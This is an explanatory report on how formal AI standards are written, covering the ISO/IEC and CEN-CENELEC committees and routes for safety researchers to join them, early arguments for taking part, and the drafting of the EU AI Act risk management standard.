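# AI Safety Researchers in Formal Standards Development

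## What formal standards are and how a safety researcher can take part in writing them

A formal standard is a technical document that a recognised body adopts by a set procedure, so that many organisations can do the same thing in the same way. Engineers have long had standards for screw threads, electrical plugs and food testing. Committees now write them for artificial intelligence too, on matters such as risk management and data quality, and lawmakers, auditors and buyers rely on these standards. Since 2019, some researchers who worry about catastrophic harm from advanced AI have argued that people like them should sit on those committees, and a small number now do.

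Safety researchers here means people in nonprofits, universities and institutes whose main concern is large-scale or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as a capable system escaping its operators' control or helping somebody build a biological weapon. Public-interest groups with other concerns also sit on standards committees. Consumer organisations want safe products and honest information. Rights groups worry about discrimination and surveillance, which AI systems already in use can inflict on identifiable people. Safety researchers usually want a standard to demand more, but trade unions may want it to cover less, because they also fear that standards will reach too far. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society, insisted in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards remain technical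 tools and not cover working conditions or collective bargaining.

### A standard and its neighbours

Under the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation, a standard is a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous application, and "with which compliance is not compulsory". Voluntary compliance distinguishes a standard from a law. Newcomers easily confuse standards with several other documents that AI companies follow or write, but those are not standards because no recognised body has adopted them.

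The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency, not a formal standards body, despite its name. It publishes voluntary guidance, such as its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, and decides the final wording itself. A profile adapts a general framework or standard to one kind of system or risk, and people outside any official body can write one. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice sets out how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. National standards bodies never voted on the code. A safety framework is a policy that a frontier developer (a company training the most capable general-purpose models) writes and publishes about itself, and can revise. It states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what the developer does when it finds them.

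### How a voluntary text acquires force

EU lawmakers specified outcomes in the AI Act and left the methods to engineers. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in a since-updated guide to AI Act standards, illustrate this with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as hiring or in certain regulated products. Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after all precautions be "acceptable", and Article 8 ties that judgement to the state of the art. Neither article specifies to whom the risk must be acceptable. A standard could specify this, and could also prescribe a panel from several disciplines to make the judgement, methods for estimating the remaining risk, or a checklist of hazards that any competent team should know. Pouget and colleagues think AI experts are unlikely to produce numerical limits like those food scientists can set for lead, because the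 field is too varied and has no long record of products in use. The standards will mostly prescribe processes that need expert judgement to run, so much depends on how the drafters word them.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested in support of a law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities and courts presume that a company which follows the standard meets the matching legal requirement. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, describes this presumption of conformity as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which must then disprove conformity. A company may still ignore the standard and argue from the text of the law that it complies.

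The Commission says only harmonised standards carry this benefit, so the Code of Practice does not. The AI standards now in preparation that would carry it cover high-risk systems, but the general-purpose models that most worry safety researchers come under the Code.

Outside this mechanism, standards bind less strictly. Governments can adopt or adapt international standards into their own law (Kerry, 2024, *Small yards, big tents*). Buyers can require a standard in a contract or public tender, and auditors can certify companies against one. ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, is suited to certification, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not prove compliance with the AI Act. The Commission found that the standard's aims and definitions did not match what the Act requires of a quality management system,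 and asked for a separate European standard.

### The bodies that matter

Two international organisations, ISO and IEC, run a joint committee on AI standards called SC 42 (in full, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42). They work through national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, so a researcher normally reaches the committee through one of these bodies. SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

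CEN and CENELEC are two of the three European standards organisations that the EU recognises. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards that support the AI Act. It had 18 published documents and 35 in development on the same date. CEN and CENELEC have tasked it with adopting suitable international standards, including those of SC 42, and writing new ones where European law or values call for them. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat.

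The standards arm of IEEE, a professional association of engineers, works through members instead of national delegations. Kerry counted about 20 IEEE standards on AI and machine learning by March 2024. He describes NIST as a convenor and stakeholder in an industry-led American system. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

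### From request to citation

A European standard for the AI Act passes through six stages, which Pouget and colleagues describe. CEN and CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) contains the detailed rules.

A harmonised standard begins with a request drafted by Commission officials, which lists the parts of the law to cover and sets a delivery date. The officials consult the standards organisations and other interested groups, then seek the approval of EU governments. An outsider who influences the request changes the scope of the work but not the standard's wording. Scope still matters, because a standard that CEN and CENELEC write on their own initiative, without a request, cannot become a harmonised one.

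A working group of technical experts then drafts the standard. National standards bodies appoint experts to the group, and organisations with observer status can send others. An individual has the most freedom to change the text at this stage, because the experts propose and argue over the actual clauses. They rarely start from scratch, since the rules direct them to look first for suitable international work, and they may adopt a text from SC 42 whole or with modifications. A researcher who wants a particular sentence in a European standard may therefore have needed to argue for it some years earlier, in a different committee.

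Once the committee reaches consensus on a complete draft, it sends the draft out for enquiry. National bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment, or 16 if one of them asked for more time beforehand, and members of the public can comment too. The comments go back to the working group, where the experts may find that countries have asked for opposite changes. They can look for a compromise, reject a comment and risk a "no" vote from that country at the next stage, or delete the disputed passage, even if the standard then no longer covers everything the Commission asked for. Deletion is a particular problem for safety researchers, because demanding requirements are likely to be disputed and deleting them is an easy way to end the dispute. A very hostile response can force a rewrite and a second enquiry, but the rules don't allow a third.

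Almost nobody can change the substance of a standard by the time of the formal vote. National bodies vote yes or no, without conditions, and must give reasons for a no. Staff correct obvious editorial errors, and other comments wait for the next review of the standard. Only the Technical Board, which supervises the committees, can allow a limited technical change, in exceptional cases and to prevent a deficient standard. In CEN, approval requires 55% of the votes cast, and the countries voting yes must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority and 71% of weighted votes.

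The January 2026 rules gave national bodies eight weeks for the formal vote. Under the timetable in CEN and CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, this period drops to four weeks starting in the last quarter of 2026. From the first quarter of 2027, a draft that passes its enquiry will go straight to publication unless the committee has agreed on technical changes. Committees could already skip the vote in that situation, but skipping it will become the norm. The enquiry will then in effect be the last chance for anyone outside the working group to alter the text. A committee in a hurry will also have a reason to reject technical comments, because accepting one brings back the formal vote.

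Once a standard is published, its wording can change only through a correction, an amendment or a new edition. The committee must review the standard at least every five years. National bodies must adopt the text as an identical national standard and withdraw any standard that conflicts with it.

In the last stage, the Commission assesses the published standard against its own request and the AI Act, and cites it in the Official Journal if it is satisfied. Commission officials do not draft the standard, but several sit in JTC 21 as "European Counsellors", attend its meetings down to the smallest groups and give feedback on drafts. They have influence because the Commission can withhold citation, and a standard without citation brings no presumption of conformity. If standards arrive late, the Act also allows the Commission to issue "common specifications" as interim guidance.

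### Consensus, editors and closed doors

These committees can reach consensus without unanimity. The chair, who has no vote, must first try for a unanimous decision and then judge whether any sustained opposition remains. If every effort fails, the national members can decide by majority, and the record must show who still objected. Working group experts serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates, but the rules advise them to know their countries' positions so that the draft does not fail later. An objection backed by a national body therefore carries more weight than the same objection from one expert alone.

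The editor, or project leader, has much of the practical influence over a standard. This expert puts the group's decisions into words and proposes how to resolve each comment. The committee is formally responsible for the resolutions, but when volunteers face a long list of comments, a resolution that is already drafted has an advantage over one that somebody still has to write.

Experts may not reveal ongoing discussions or the contents of working drafts, so a researcher cannot post a weak clause online and ask colleagues for a better one. Confidentiality also makes it hard to verify who influenced a standard. Outsiders can see the enquiry draft and the final text, but not who made the changes or why, so claims of success in committee depend largely on participants' own accounts.

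CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, and by default no one reimburses their travel. A company can treat the time as a business expense, but a small nonprofit has to raise money for it. Experts accept a code of conduct that commits them to work for the net benefit of Europe, even against the preferences of whoever pays their salary. Critics whom Pouget and colleagues cite doubt that this is enough and argue that well-resourced technology companies dominate the process. The Commission reports that StandICT.eu, a programme for European experts in international standards work, has distributed over €7 million in public money to more than 900 people. That averages roughly €7,800 each, which is enough for travel and some weeks of work but far less than a salary.

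### Ways in

The table sets out the main routes. The euro figures are CEN and CENELEC's annual rates for 2022.

| Route | What it permits | Vote | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standards body | Shape the country's comments and votes; draft in a working group, if the body appoints the researcher | Indirect, through the country's vote | Usually a participation fee |
| Liaison organisation | Read working drafts, submit text, send experts to working groups | None | €570 per committee |
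| Partner organisation | The same, plus a voice in general policy; extra rights of comment for EU-recognised societal groups | None | €5,700 (CEN) or €3,420 (CENELEC), plus €570 per committee |
| NIST consortium | Contribute to NIST's work on AI | No ballot | Staff time |
| Public comment | Comment on a complete draft at enquiry, or on draft NIST guidance | None | Time to read and write |

The national route is the usual one, and CEN and CENELEC direct newcomers to it. It is also the only route that leads to a vote. One membership can give access to several committees. Luxembourg's national committee on AI, for example, gives its 28 delegates access to both JTC 21 and SC 42. A researcher may find it easier to influence a committee of that size than a large one in Germany or France, though Luxembourg's position carries little weight under the population test in CEN's voting rules.

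Liaison status suits an organisation with members in several countries. CEN and CENELEC's *The concept of Cooperation with European Organizations and other stakeholders* (2021) requires an applicant to have members from at least four CEN or CENELEC countries, represent a significant part of the European interest in its field, and put forward the agreed view of its members, not the private opinion of whoever attends. A nonprofit with one office and a dozen staff would struggle to qualify. Academics could instead take part through an EU-funded research project, whose consortium can hold liaison status for as long as the project runs.

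OWASP, a software security nonprofit, shows what liaison status adds. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, its expert Rob van der Veer (2024) told its board that OWASP applied in January 2024 and that the vote among European countries took six weeks. He put the fee at about $700 a year for each working group, but the published tariff charges per committee and covers its working groups. Van der Veer already sat in JTC 21's cybersecurity group as an expert from the Netherlands and had been bringing OWASP material into it. But this depended on him alone, and some participants questioned OWASP's standing. As a liaison, OWASP could send colleagues to join or replace him and submit text as an official partner.

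European stakeholder organisations have stronger rights if the EU recognises them as representing consumers, the environment or social interests. They can join any technical committee. They can also comment on a draft at the formal vote, when other partners no longer can, and file a formal opinion on it. Some receive EU money to take part. None of these categories was designed for catastrophic risk, and a safety nonprofit fits them poorly, so for safety researchers these organisations are mostly possible allies.

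In the United States, organisations can join the NIST AI Consortium, formerly the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Members contribute to NIST's work, and NIST decides what to publish. Almost anyone can comment publicly on drafts, in Europe or at NIST. In Europe, however, public comment comes after the structure of a draft is in place, and commenters do not take part when the experts decide how to respond.

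There is some disagreement about why so few outsiders use these routes. CEN and CENELEC (2025) say that they want more academics and civil society groups, and name lack of awareness and knowledge of the system as one of the biggest barriers. In the responses that Pouget and colleagues summarise, many of those calling for reform cite a lack of money. Both explanations could be true, but only the second explains why some people who know the system well still cannot afford the time to take part. The Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average.

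The rules may soon change in researchers' favour. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation that would repeal the 2012 one (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to secure effective participation by academia and civil society, and cut the average time to develop a standard to four years. The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised, and allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the system, under safeguards. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to examine and adopt it.

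## The first arguments for taking part, and what became of them

In April 2019 Peter Cihon of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to humanity's survival, published *Standards for AI Governance*, a long argument that AI safety needed people on standards committees. He addressed it to labs and researchers who he thought were leaving others to write the rules. A 2022 forum post explained how safety practices might pass through standards into law, and a 2023 project paid people to study how standards had worked in other industries.

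### Cihon's case in 2019

Cihon began with the risk that a government competing to attract an AI industry might relax oversight, and that others might then feel pressure to do the same. A new treaty body like the International Atomic Energy Agency might help, but someone would first have to design it. Cihon therefore turned to ISO, IEC and IEEE, which already had procedures, members and worldwide reach. If governments later created a specialised agency, it could take over the standards these bodies had written.

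He hoped that standards would build trust. Rival states can meet in a standards committee and agree on something small, such as a definition or a way of measuring what an AI system can do, and later agreements can build on it. His precedent was the effort to protect the ozone layer, in which the Vienna Convention set out a framework and the Montreal Protocol followed with commitments that countries adopted worldwide. If a lab made a credible public commitment to a standard, its competitors would learn something about how it works, and the lab would not have to publish research that somebody could misuse.

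Standards also spread good practice to organisations that might not have developed it themselves. In 2017, ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, had nearly 40,000 certifications in 159 countries. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had more than 360,000 in 171 countries, even though certification could cost a company more than $100,000 per facility. But large environmental problems remained after companies had spent a good deal to follow ISO 14001, so Cihon warned readers not to expect a complete solution from AI standards either.

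For enforcement, Cihon relied on the laws, contracts and audits that already give voluntary standards force. The US Department of Defense, for example, writes some into its software contracts, and large companies demand them of suppliers. Compliance can also help a company defend a lawsuit or lower its insurance premiums. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require member states to use suitable international standards when they regulate products. Cihon acknowledged that the WTO route was weak. In 2015 there were about 25,000 notices of national measures and only six disputes, and the rules do not cover fundamental research.

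How much outside pressure a standard needs depends on who gains from it. Companies adopt what Cihon called network standards, such as a shared Wi-Fi protocol, without being pushed, because everyone gains from them. A limit on pollution is different, because each company does better if it ignores the limit while its rivals comply. Cihon called such rules enforced standards, since somebody has to check whether companies comply and reward compliance or punish violations. A safety procedure for AI research is like the pollution limit. It takes up the lab's time and governs work that no customer sees or buys, so labs have little market incentive to follow it. Cihon knew of no precedent for a standard governing fundamental research, and thought one for AI unlikely without a concerted effort by the AI community.

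Cihon's readers might have objected that standards make a technology cheaper to develop and deploy, which in AI could speed up the race that worried him. He answered that standards committees would lower these costs with or without safety researchers, so staying away would not slow AI down and would leave fewer people to argue for safety. This is a good answer if the committees can manage without the researchers' help and reputation. But Cihon also believed that experts lend legitimacy to a standard by taking part. He counted this as an advantage, and did not consider that their participation would lend the same legitimacy to a weak standard.

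He was hopeful about what one person could achieve. An expert on a standards committee helps write the text, while legislators may ignore a researcher's testimony. Standards bodies also expect participants to argue on technical grounds, which suits researchers. People who run committees describe a less orderly process. NISO's *Time, Commitment, and Consensus* (2026), from an American standards body for libraries and publishing, says the obstacles are social in more than 80% of cases. Members have different values or business aims, or their personalities clash. The figure looks like an insider's estimate, but it suggests that a researcher needs patience and allies at least as much as technical knowledge.

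The labs that shared Cihon's concerns were mostly missing from this work. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that feeds into SC 42, and none sat on the British one. IEEE's working groups had very few volunteers from such organisations. OpenAI's charter mentioned sharing standards research, but only for a later time, when the company expected to publish less of its other work.

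### What he asked people to do

Cihon's first recommendation was to join the standards work already under way. He thought influence in a standards body required technical expertise, money, timely information and knowledge of the institution, and that the AI research community had only the first two. Researchers could acquire the rest by joining national committees and IEEE working groups. Multinational associations such as the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by leading AI companies, could become liaisons. He preferred SC 42 to IEEE because ISO standards had more routes into law. The best opening he found there was a technical report on the robustness of neural networks. He admitted that such work was preliminary, and valued it partly for the experience participants would gain.

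Researchers could also write standards elsewhere and hand them over once finished. Bell Laboratories' C programming language and Adobe's PDF format both became ISO standards this way. An organisation can apply for the right to put finished specifications directly to a vote of the national bodies, and over a hundred standards had gone through that procedure by the time he wrote.

Cihon's third recommendation was to research what an AI safety standard should contain. He sketched a process standard that would begin as a checklist. Before starting a project, researchers would record a precise specification, the measures they had taken to make the system robust, and their methods of assurance. Later versions could sort projects by risk and set safeguards for each level. Outsiders could certify compliance, perhaps by monitoring researchers' use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time.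 A second standard would set out a uniform way to measure the capabilities of AI systems, which states could refer to in an agreement. He wanted a plan for each standard that identified its likely first adopters. He saw no need for safety researchers in areas such as self-driving cars, where manufacturers and governments already had enough reason to want good standards.

Finally, he wanted standards to change habits inside labs. Software could require researchers to answer a checklist of questions about safety risks before they could train a model, and after enough repetitions the questions would become routine.

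FHI (Cihon's institute), the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and university centres at Berkeley (CLTC) and Cambridge (CFI) acted on similar views in a joint submission to NIST. They agreed that technical standards would play a crucial role in trustworthy AI, and urged the US government, with NIST in the lead, to engage actively in the standards work already under way.

### From best practice to law

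The AI governance researchers Cullen O'Keefe, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung returned to the subject in August 2022 with a forum post, *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They described a process in which researchers develop a practice that makes AI systems safer, a standards body turns it into a standard, and regulators later draw on the standard. Improving the practice or the standard may therefore also improve the law, possibly years before legislators take up the issue.

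The three authors listed practices that might be worth standardising and some drawbacks, including the secrecy of committee work. A standard incorporated into law can cost hundreds of dollars to read, and one commenter pointed to an Australian petition for free or affordable access, which had 22,526 signatures. The authors also warned in a footnote that researchers' time has other uses and shouldn't be treated lightly.

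Cihon replied in the comments that he agreed about the time, and suggested that labs copy large companies, which employ staff to follow the committees. These staff could bring an expert to a single meeting, or circulate a draft inside the lab and send back the comments. Individuals could do the same for the wider community, as Tony Barrett was already doing with NIST. Cihon had become more cautious about standards, which he thought rarely influence the most advanced developers. He suggested that people worried about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) might need their own standards organisation.

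He also asked whether safety experts supported the listed practices, and proposed a regular survey of which ones were mature enough to standardise. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reported a similar survey the following year. It sent 50 statements about what leading labs should do to 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society, and 51 of them replied. On average, they agreed with every statement. About 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit their models, restrict unsafe uses, and have people attack the models to find weaknesses.

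That is unusually strong agreement, but only about what labs should do. A committee has to settle which tests to run, what result is bad enough to stop a release, and who may act as auditor. The survey also did not quite address Cihon's question, because an expert can believe that every lab should test for dangerous capabilities and still think the tests are too immature to put into a standard.

### Leong's objection

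Chris Leong, another commenter, doubted that standards could regulate transformative AI effectively. Leong argued that a developer would have to go beyond any standard to be safe, so working through one would only be a distraction. While the most careful developers lost time complying, a careless one could ignore the standard and win the race to build the most powerful systems.

A commenter who worked on standards, and admitted to being biased, replied with the example of the web. Browsers and servers from many companies work together because standards bodies agreed on shared protocols, which was a hard coordination problem at the time. The commenter also expected the leading AI developers to take part, because they would have the resources and face public scrutiny. Leong objected that web protocols had led to countless security flaws, which engineers had patched afterwards. The commenter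 then cited encryption, where many messaging services use the same well-tested protocol and fix newly found weaknesses quickly. Leong accepted that standards could help with security, but still thought them a distraction from alignment.

Cihon's distinction between network and enforced standards explains why the example of the web did not settle whether voluntary standards would work for AI safety. A company that ignores web protocols loses its users, but a developer that skips an expensive safety procedure may gain a lead. Encryption is a somewhat better comparison because it is a safety measure, but a messaging company benefits from its own good encryption even if its rivals have none. Leong's objection concerns precautions that burden the developer and mostly protect other people. As Cihon had said in 2019, voluntary standards for such precautions are weak unless somebody enforces them.

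Another reply was that standards would not solve alignment but could still help. They could steer research towards useful subjects, such as how models work internally. They could also slow an AI system's escape from human control, for instance by limiting its internet access, and give states a basis for monitoring one another's AI development. Leong's objection has less force against these uses, because they do not require a standard to make a system safe by itself.

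Seb Krier supported the idea but expected trouble reaching consensus with people who had different incentives. He suggested imagining a negotiation over AI standards with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who has dismissed fears of catastrophe, and asking where the two sides would disagree. He also wanted research on when and why companies deviate from standards, and asked what the AI equivalent of Volkswagen's emissions scandal would look like.

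### Paying for evidence from other industries

Nobody in these exchanges had much evidence about how well standards prevent harm. When Cihon announced his report on a forum in 2019, a reader asked for an example of an international standard that companies had widely followed and that had prevented harm at a reasonable cost. The only substantive answer was about energy efficiency, where national programmes such as America's Energy Star had sometimes spread to other countries. Georgetown University's research centre CSET and the Center for a New American Security ran workshops on past standards in autumn 2022.

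Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out to collect many such cases. In *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards* (2023), he described how he thought an AI safety standard might take hold. A government agency, nonprofit or industry association publishes it, and some companies announce that they will follow it. They might do so because they think the standard is good, because they want good publicity, because important employees or customers want it, or because they hope competitors will follow. Breaking that promise would then be embarrassing. Over time, the standard's authors can tighten it and its enforcement, and lay the groundwork for national or even international regulation.

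He wanted case studies because people working on this disagreed about basic questions: who should draft the standard, how expensive it could be before companies refused it, and whether outsiders should check companies' claims. He was most interested in standards for dangerous work, such as nuclear power and high-security biology labs, and in standards whose auditors must expect to be deceived, as in finance. He also asked for failures, such as credit ratings, which had led supposedly cautious institutions to take on too much risk. The available knowledge was patchy. In his own post, for example, he repeated a report that some regulators work every day inside the financial companies they supervise, then struck it out when he could not confirm it.

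The pay was $75 an hour or more for up to 50 hours of work per study, so the full 50 hours at the lowest rate came to $3,750. Authors did not need to be experts. Karnofsky expected each study to run 10 to 50 pages, with the main lessons in the first few.

*Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (Karnofsky, June 2024) reported that the project had produced several dozen studies, which Karnofsky had found informative and helpful. He published a spreadsheet linking to those he had permission to share, including studies of nuclear safety standards and the Basel III banking rules. He had hoped to write up his reflections but had not managed to after a year.

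The findings he did write down came from a trial study of farm animal welfare, based on a conversation with Lewis Bollard, a specialist in the field. Some welfare standards mostly describe what the industry already does, and nearly every company follows them. Fewer companies follow the stricter standards that independent nonprofits maintain. The first version of a standard matters a great deal, because later revisions tend to aim for about the level of participation the standard already has. Bollard also thought protests by activists who had no part in writing the standards had been important in persuading many companies to accept stricter ones over the previous decade.

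For AI, this means a quickly adopted standard will probably be easy to meet, and raising it later may take years of outside pressure. Safety researchers who believe dangerous systems are close may not have that long. Karnofsky shared this worry. His impression was that standards often take a very long time to form and spread, and he wanted to "speedrun" the process by learning from other industries' mistakes.

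Readers of his call suggested more cases. One traced the four safety levels used in biology labs to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists proposed four levels of containment for genetic engineering. The US National Institutes of Health drew heavily on the conference for its guidelines. The case is encouraging for safety researchers because the scientists' proposals reached official guidance without a long process in standards committees. Another reader suggested HIPAA, the American law on health records, which had apparently not kept up with later uses of large datasets.

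A harder problem, raised by one commenter, is that nobody knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe, whereas in many industries experts broadly agree on what counts as safe. A member of JTC 21, the European committee, answered that if the experts cannot agree on any method for showing that a system is safe, the standard would contain no way for that system to comply. Its developer would then have to use one of the other options in the AI Act or keep the system off the European market. However, a committee could also delete the disputed requirement, and the system would then comply.

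### How the expectations turned out

By 2023 some people in AI safety had begun to use the word "standard" for policies that need no standards committee. *Safety standards*, a forum essay from that year, defined a safety standard as a policy that a lab agrees to follow, or that the law imposes on it, with a trigger and an obligation. In its example, a lab whose AI system can copy itself without human help must spend at least 5% of the training costs on security audits before deploying it. Frontier developers adopted similar policies, called safety frameworks, and much of the work that Cihon had wanted to see in ISO went on inside companies. The frameworks developed separately enough from international risk management standards that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) set out to compare the two. The international standards rest on decades of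 practice in other fields.

Governments also took on work that Cihon had expected of labs and researchers. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that the new government safety institutes were well placed to contribute because they had technical staff, international contacts and the authority to bring people together. Lawmakers acted without waiting for formal standards, and EU and Californian law now regulate model evaluation, risk management and incident reporting at frontier developers. Kodama and Chen explain these rules to lab staff in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026). California's law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations.

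The table sets the early expectations against the position in December 2026.

| Expectation | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies will write AI standards and governments will use them | Cihon | Largely right. SC 42 and JTC 21 are both publishing standards, though the harmonised ones for the AI Act are still in preparation. |
| Existing institutions will enforce voluntary standards | Cihon | Partly right. The means exist, but the planned harmonised standards will not cover general-purpose models. |
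| Standards will build trust between states and between labs | Cihon | Unproven. Rivals can publish a standard together without trusting each other, and Cihon proposed no way to measure trust. |
| A safety standard for basic AI research is unlikely without a concerted effort | Cihon | Right so far. The rules closest to his checklist are in developers' own frameworks, the Code of Practice and the law. |
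| One expert on a committee can have a large influence | Cihon | Plausible but hard to check, because committee discussions are confidential. |
| Safety practices will become standards, and standards will become law | O'Keefe and colleagues; Karnofsky | Half right. Frontier developers' voluntary policies did come before binding law, but the law arrived without a formal standard in between. |
| Standards will slow careful developers and miss careless ones | Leong | Untested for formal standards. California's law partly meets the objection, because it applies to developers above its threshold whether or not they volunteer. |
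| Lessons from other industries will speed up the process | Karnofsky | Not visibly in the formal system, where a European standard still takes years. Company frameworks appeared faster, but that does not show that the case studies helped. |

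## Safety nonprofits in the drafting of European standards for the AI Act

Cihon hoped in 2019 that one expert on a standards committee could have a large influence. The best European test of this is prEN 18228, JTC 21's draft standard on AI risk management, because one of its drafters came from a safety nonprofit. JTC 21 is writing the standard to support Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify, estimate and reduce the risks their systems pose to people.

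### Who took part

James Gealy is head of standardisation at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*, a profile on a British website about AI standards, lists him as co-project leader of the risk management standard. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*, which introduces an interview with him, describes the same job as co-editing. He previously worked in engineering. The OECD's profile, also called *James Gealy*, mentions fifteen years in the American and European space industries, where he trained satellite operators and worked on testing and launching spacecraft that resupply the International Space Station.

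Gealy may not have held the role from the beginning. In September 2024 JTC 21 took the unusual step of publishing its internal dashboard, as an annex to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces the newsletter with a JTC 21 task group that tries to widen participation. The dashboard lists only Renaud di Francesco as editor of the risk standard. Gealy may have joined him later, or the dashboard may have listed only one name per project.

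Other SaferAI staff have taken part as members of national delegations, which gives them a chance to influence how a country votes. ETUC's December 2025 issue mentions SaferAI representatives among the nonprofit staff who attended JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 with their national delegations. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the meeting.

Koen Holtman belongs to the AI Standards Lab, a nonprofit that writes material on AI risk for standards committees. ETUC's May 2024 issue lists him under the Netherlands and credits him with a guide for people who wanted to contribute to the risk standard.

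The Future of Life Institute's role is harder to establish. ETUC does not name it among the nonprofits in Copenhagen. In a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission named 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit as examples of civil society groups active in the committee, none of which works mainly on catastrophic risk. But the Commission also left out SaferAI, so such lists are clearly incomplete. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that JTC 21 had 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in late 2025. An unknown number of others may have staff in national delegations.

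Counts of the whole committee vary. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* gives over 300 experts. In spring 2025, the inclusiveness task group surveyed members and observers, and 146 of the 195 eligible people answered. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts over 1,000, including experts in the national bodies. Gealy and Holtman would make up 1% of the people registered for Copenhagen and at most 0.2% of the larger count, and a few more colleagues would not raise these shares much.

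So few people can only matter if they hold useful positions or do work that nobody else wants to do. There seems to be plenty of such work. Committee members interviewed for *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024) agreed that too few people were available to work on AI standards, which gives a committee good reason to let a competent volunteer draft the text. The interviewees also found the procedures hard to understand and the committee highly diplomatic, with economic and geopolitical interests at stake.

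In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with JTC 21 experts, Gornet (2025) found that people from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find time and money and were often frustrated. A team can divide the drafts among its members and send someone to each of several meetings, but a lone researcher has to choose which to follow. It therefore makes sense for a nonprofit with one or two people to spare to concentrate on a single standard, as SaferAI seems to have done in Europe.

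Some possible allies are better established than SaferAI. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, convenes Working Group 2, which is drafting the risk standard. The consumer association ANEC has people in all five working groups and receives an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU for standards work on all subjects. SaferAI is not one of the four organisations that the EU recognises and funds in this way.

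### How the risk management standard reached its enquiry

Working Group 2 met for a full day in Berlin in April 2024 and came close to agreeing on a table of contents. Some requirements would come from Article 9, and others would reflect the state of the art, as Article 8 requires. The group also expected to borrow from existing ISO standards, such as those on risk management for medical devices.

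By September, JTC 21 had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, citing what it called the specificities of the European context. It had already adopted ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, as a European standard, but it would write its own requirements to support the Act. The decision helped safety researchers in Europe, who no longer had to win the same argument in SC 42, where American and Chinese delegations also vote. It also took more time, because JTC 21 had to write the European text and get more than thirty national bodies to accept it. The working group set up three subgroups, one of which dealt only with risk acceptability.

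In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission and its Joint Research Centre reviewed all the AI Act drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. ETUC (2025) reported an invitation-only online workshop on 22 April where outsiders could comment early to inform the risk standard. In June the committee held an internal ballot. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, experts sent in many comments, including a consolidated set from a trade union task force that had met to review the drafts.

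A project leader has the most influence at this point. In JTC 21, an expert who disagrees with the editor's answer to a comment can file a reconsideration request, which the working group discusses. If nobody objects, the answer presumably stands.

The group received more than 400 reconsideration requests on the risk standard. ETUC's November 2025 issue reported that the group had settled those on the definitions and general requirements and was still working on those about the risk management process. The number of requests suggests that the project leaders could not simply write what they liked. It also indicates the workload, because someone had to prepare for each discussion.

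The group finished its draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, which had said it would assess every AI Act standard before the standard went to enquiry. The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026. iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page that reproduces the draft's opening pages, gives the original due date as 12 February 2025, almost fifteen months before the enquiry opened.

Countries consulted the public at different times. Sweden's standards body took comments until 1 July (SIS, 2026) and Finland's until 9 July (SFS, 2026). Germany's took comments on a text in German and English from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). DIN marks an earlier, English-only version as withdrawn but gives no reason. None of these catalogue entries includes the result of the national vote. iTeh forecasts publication on 30 March 2027.

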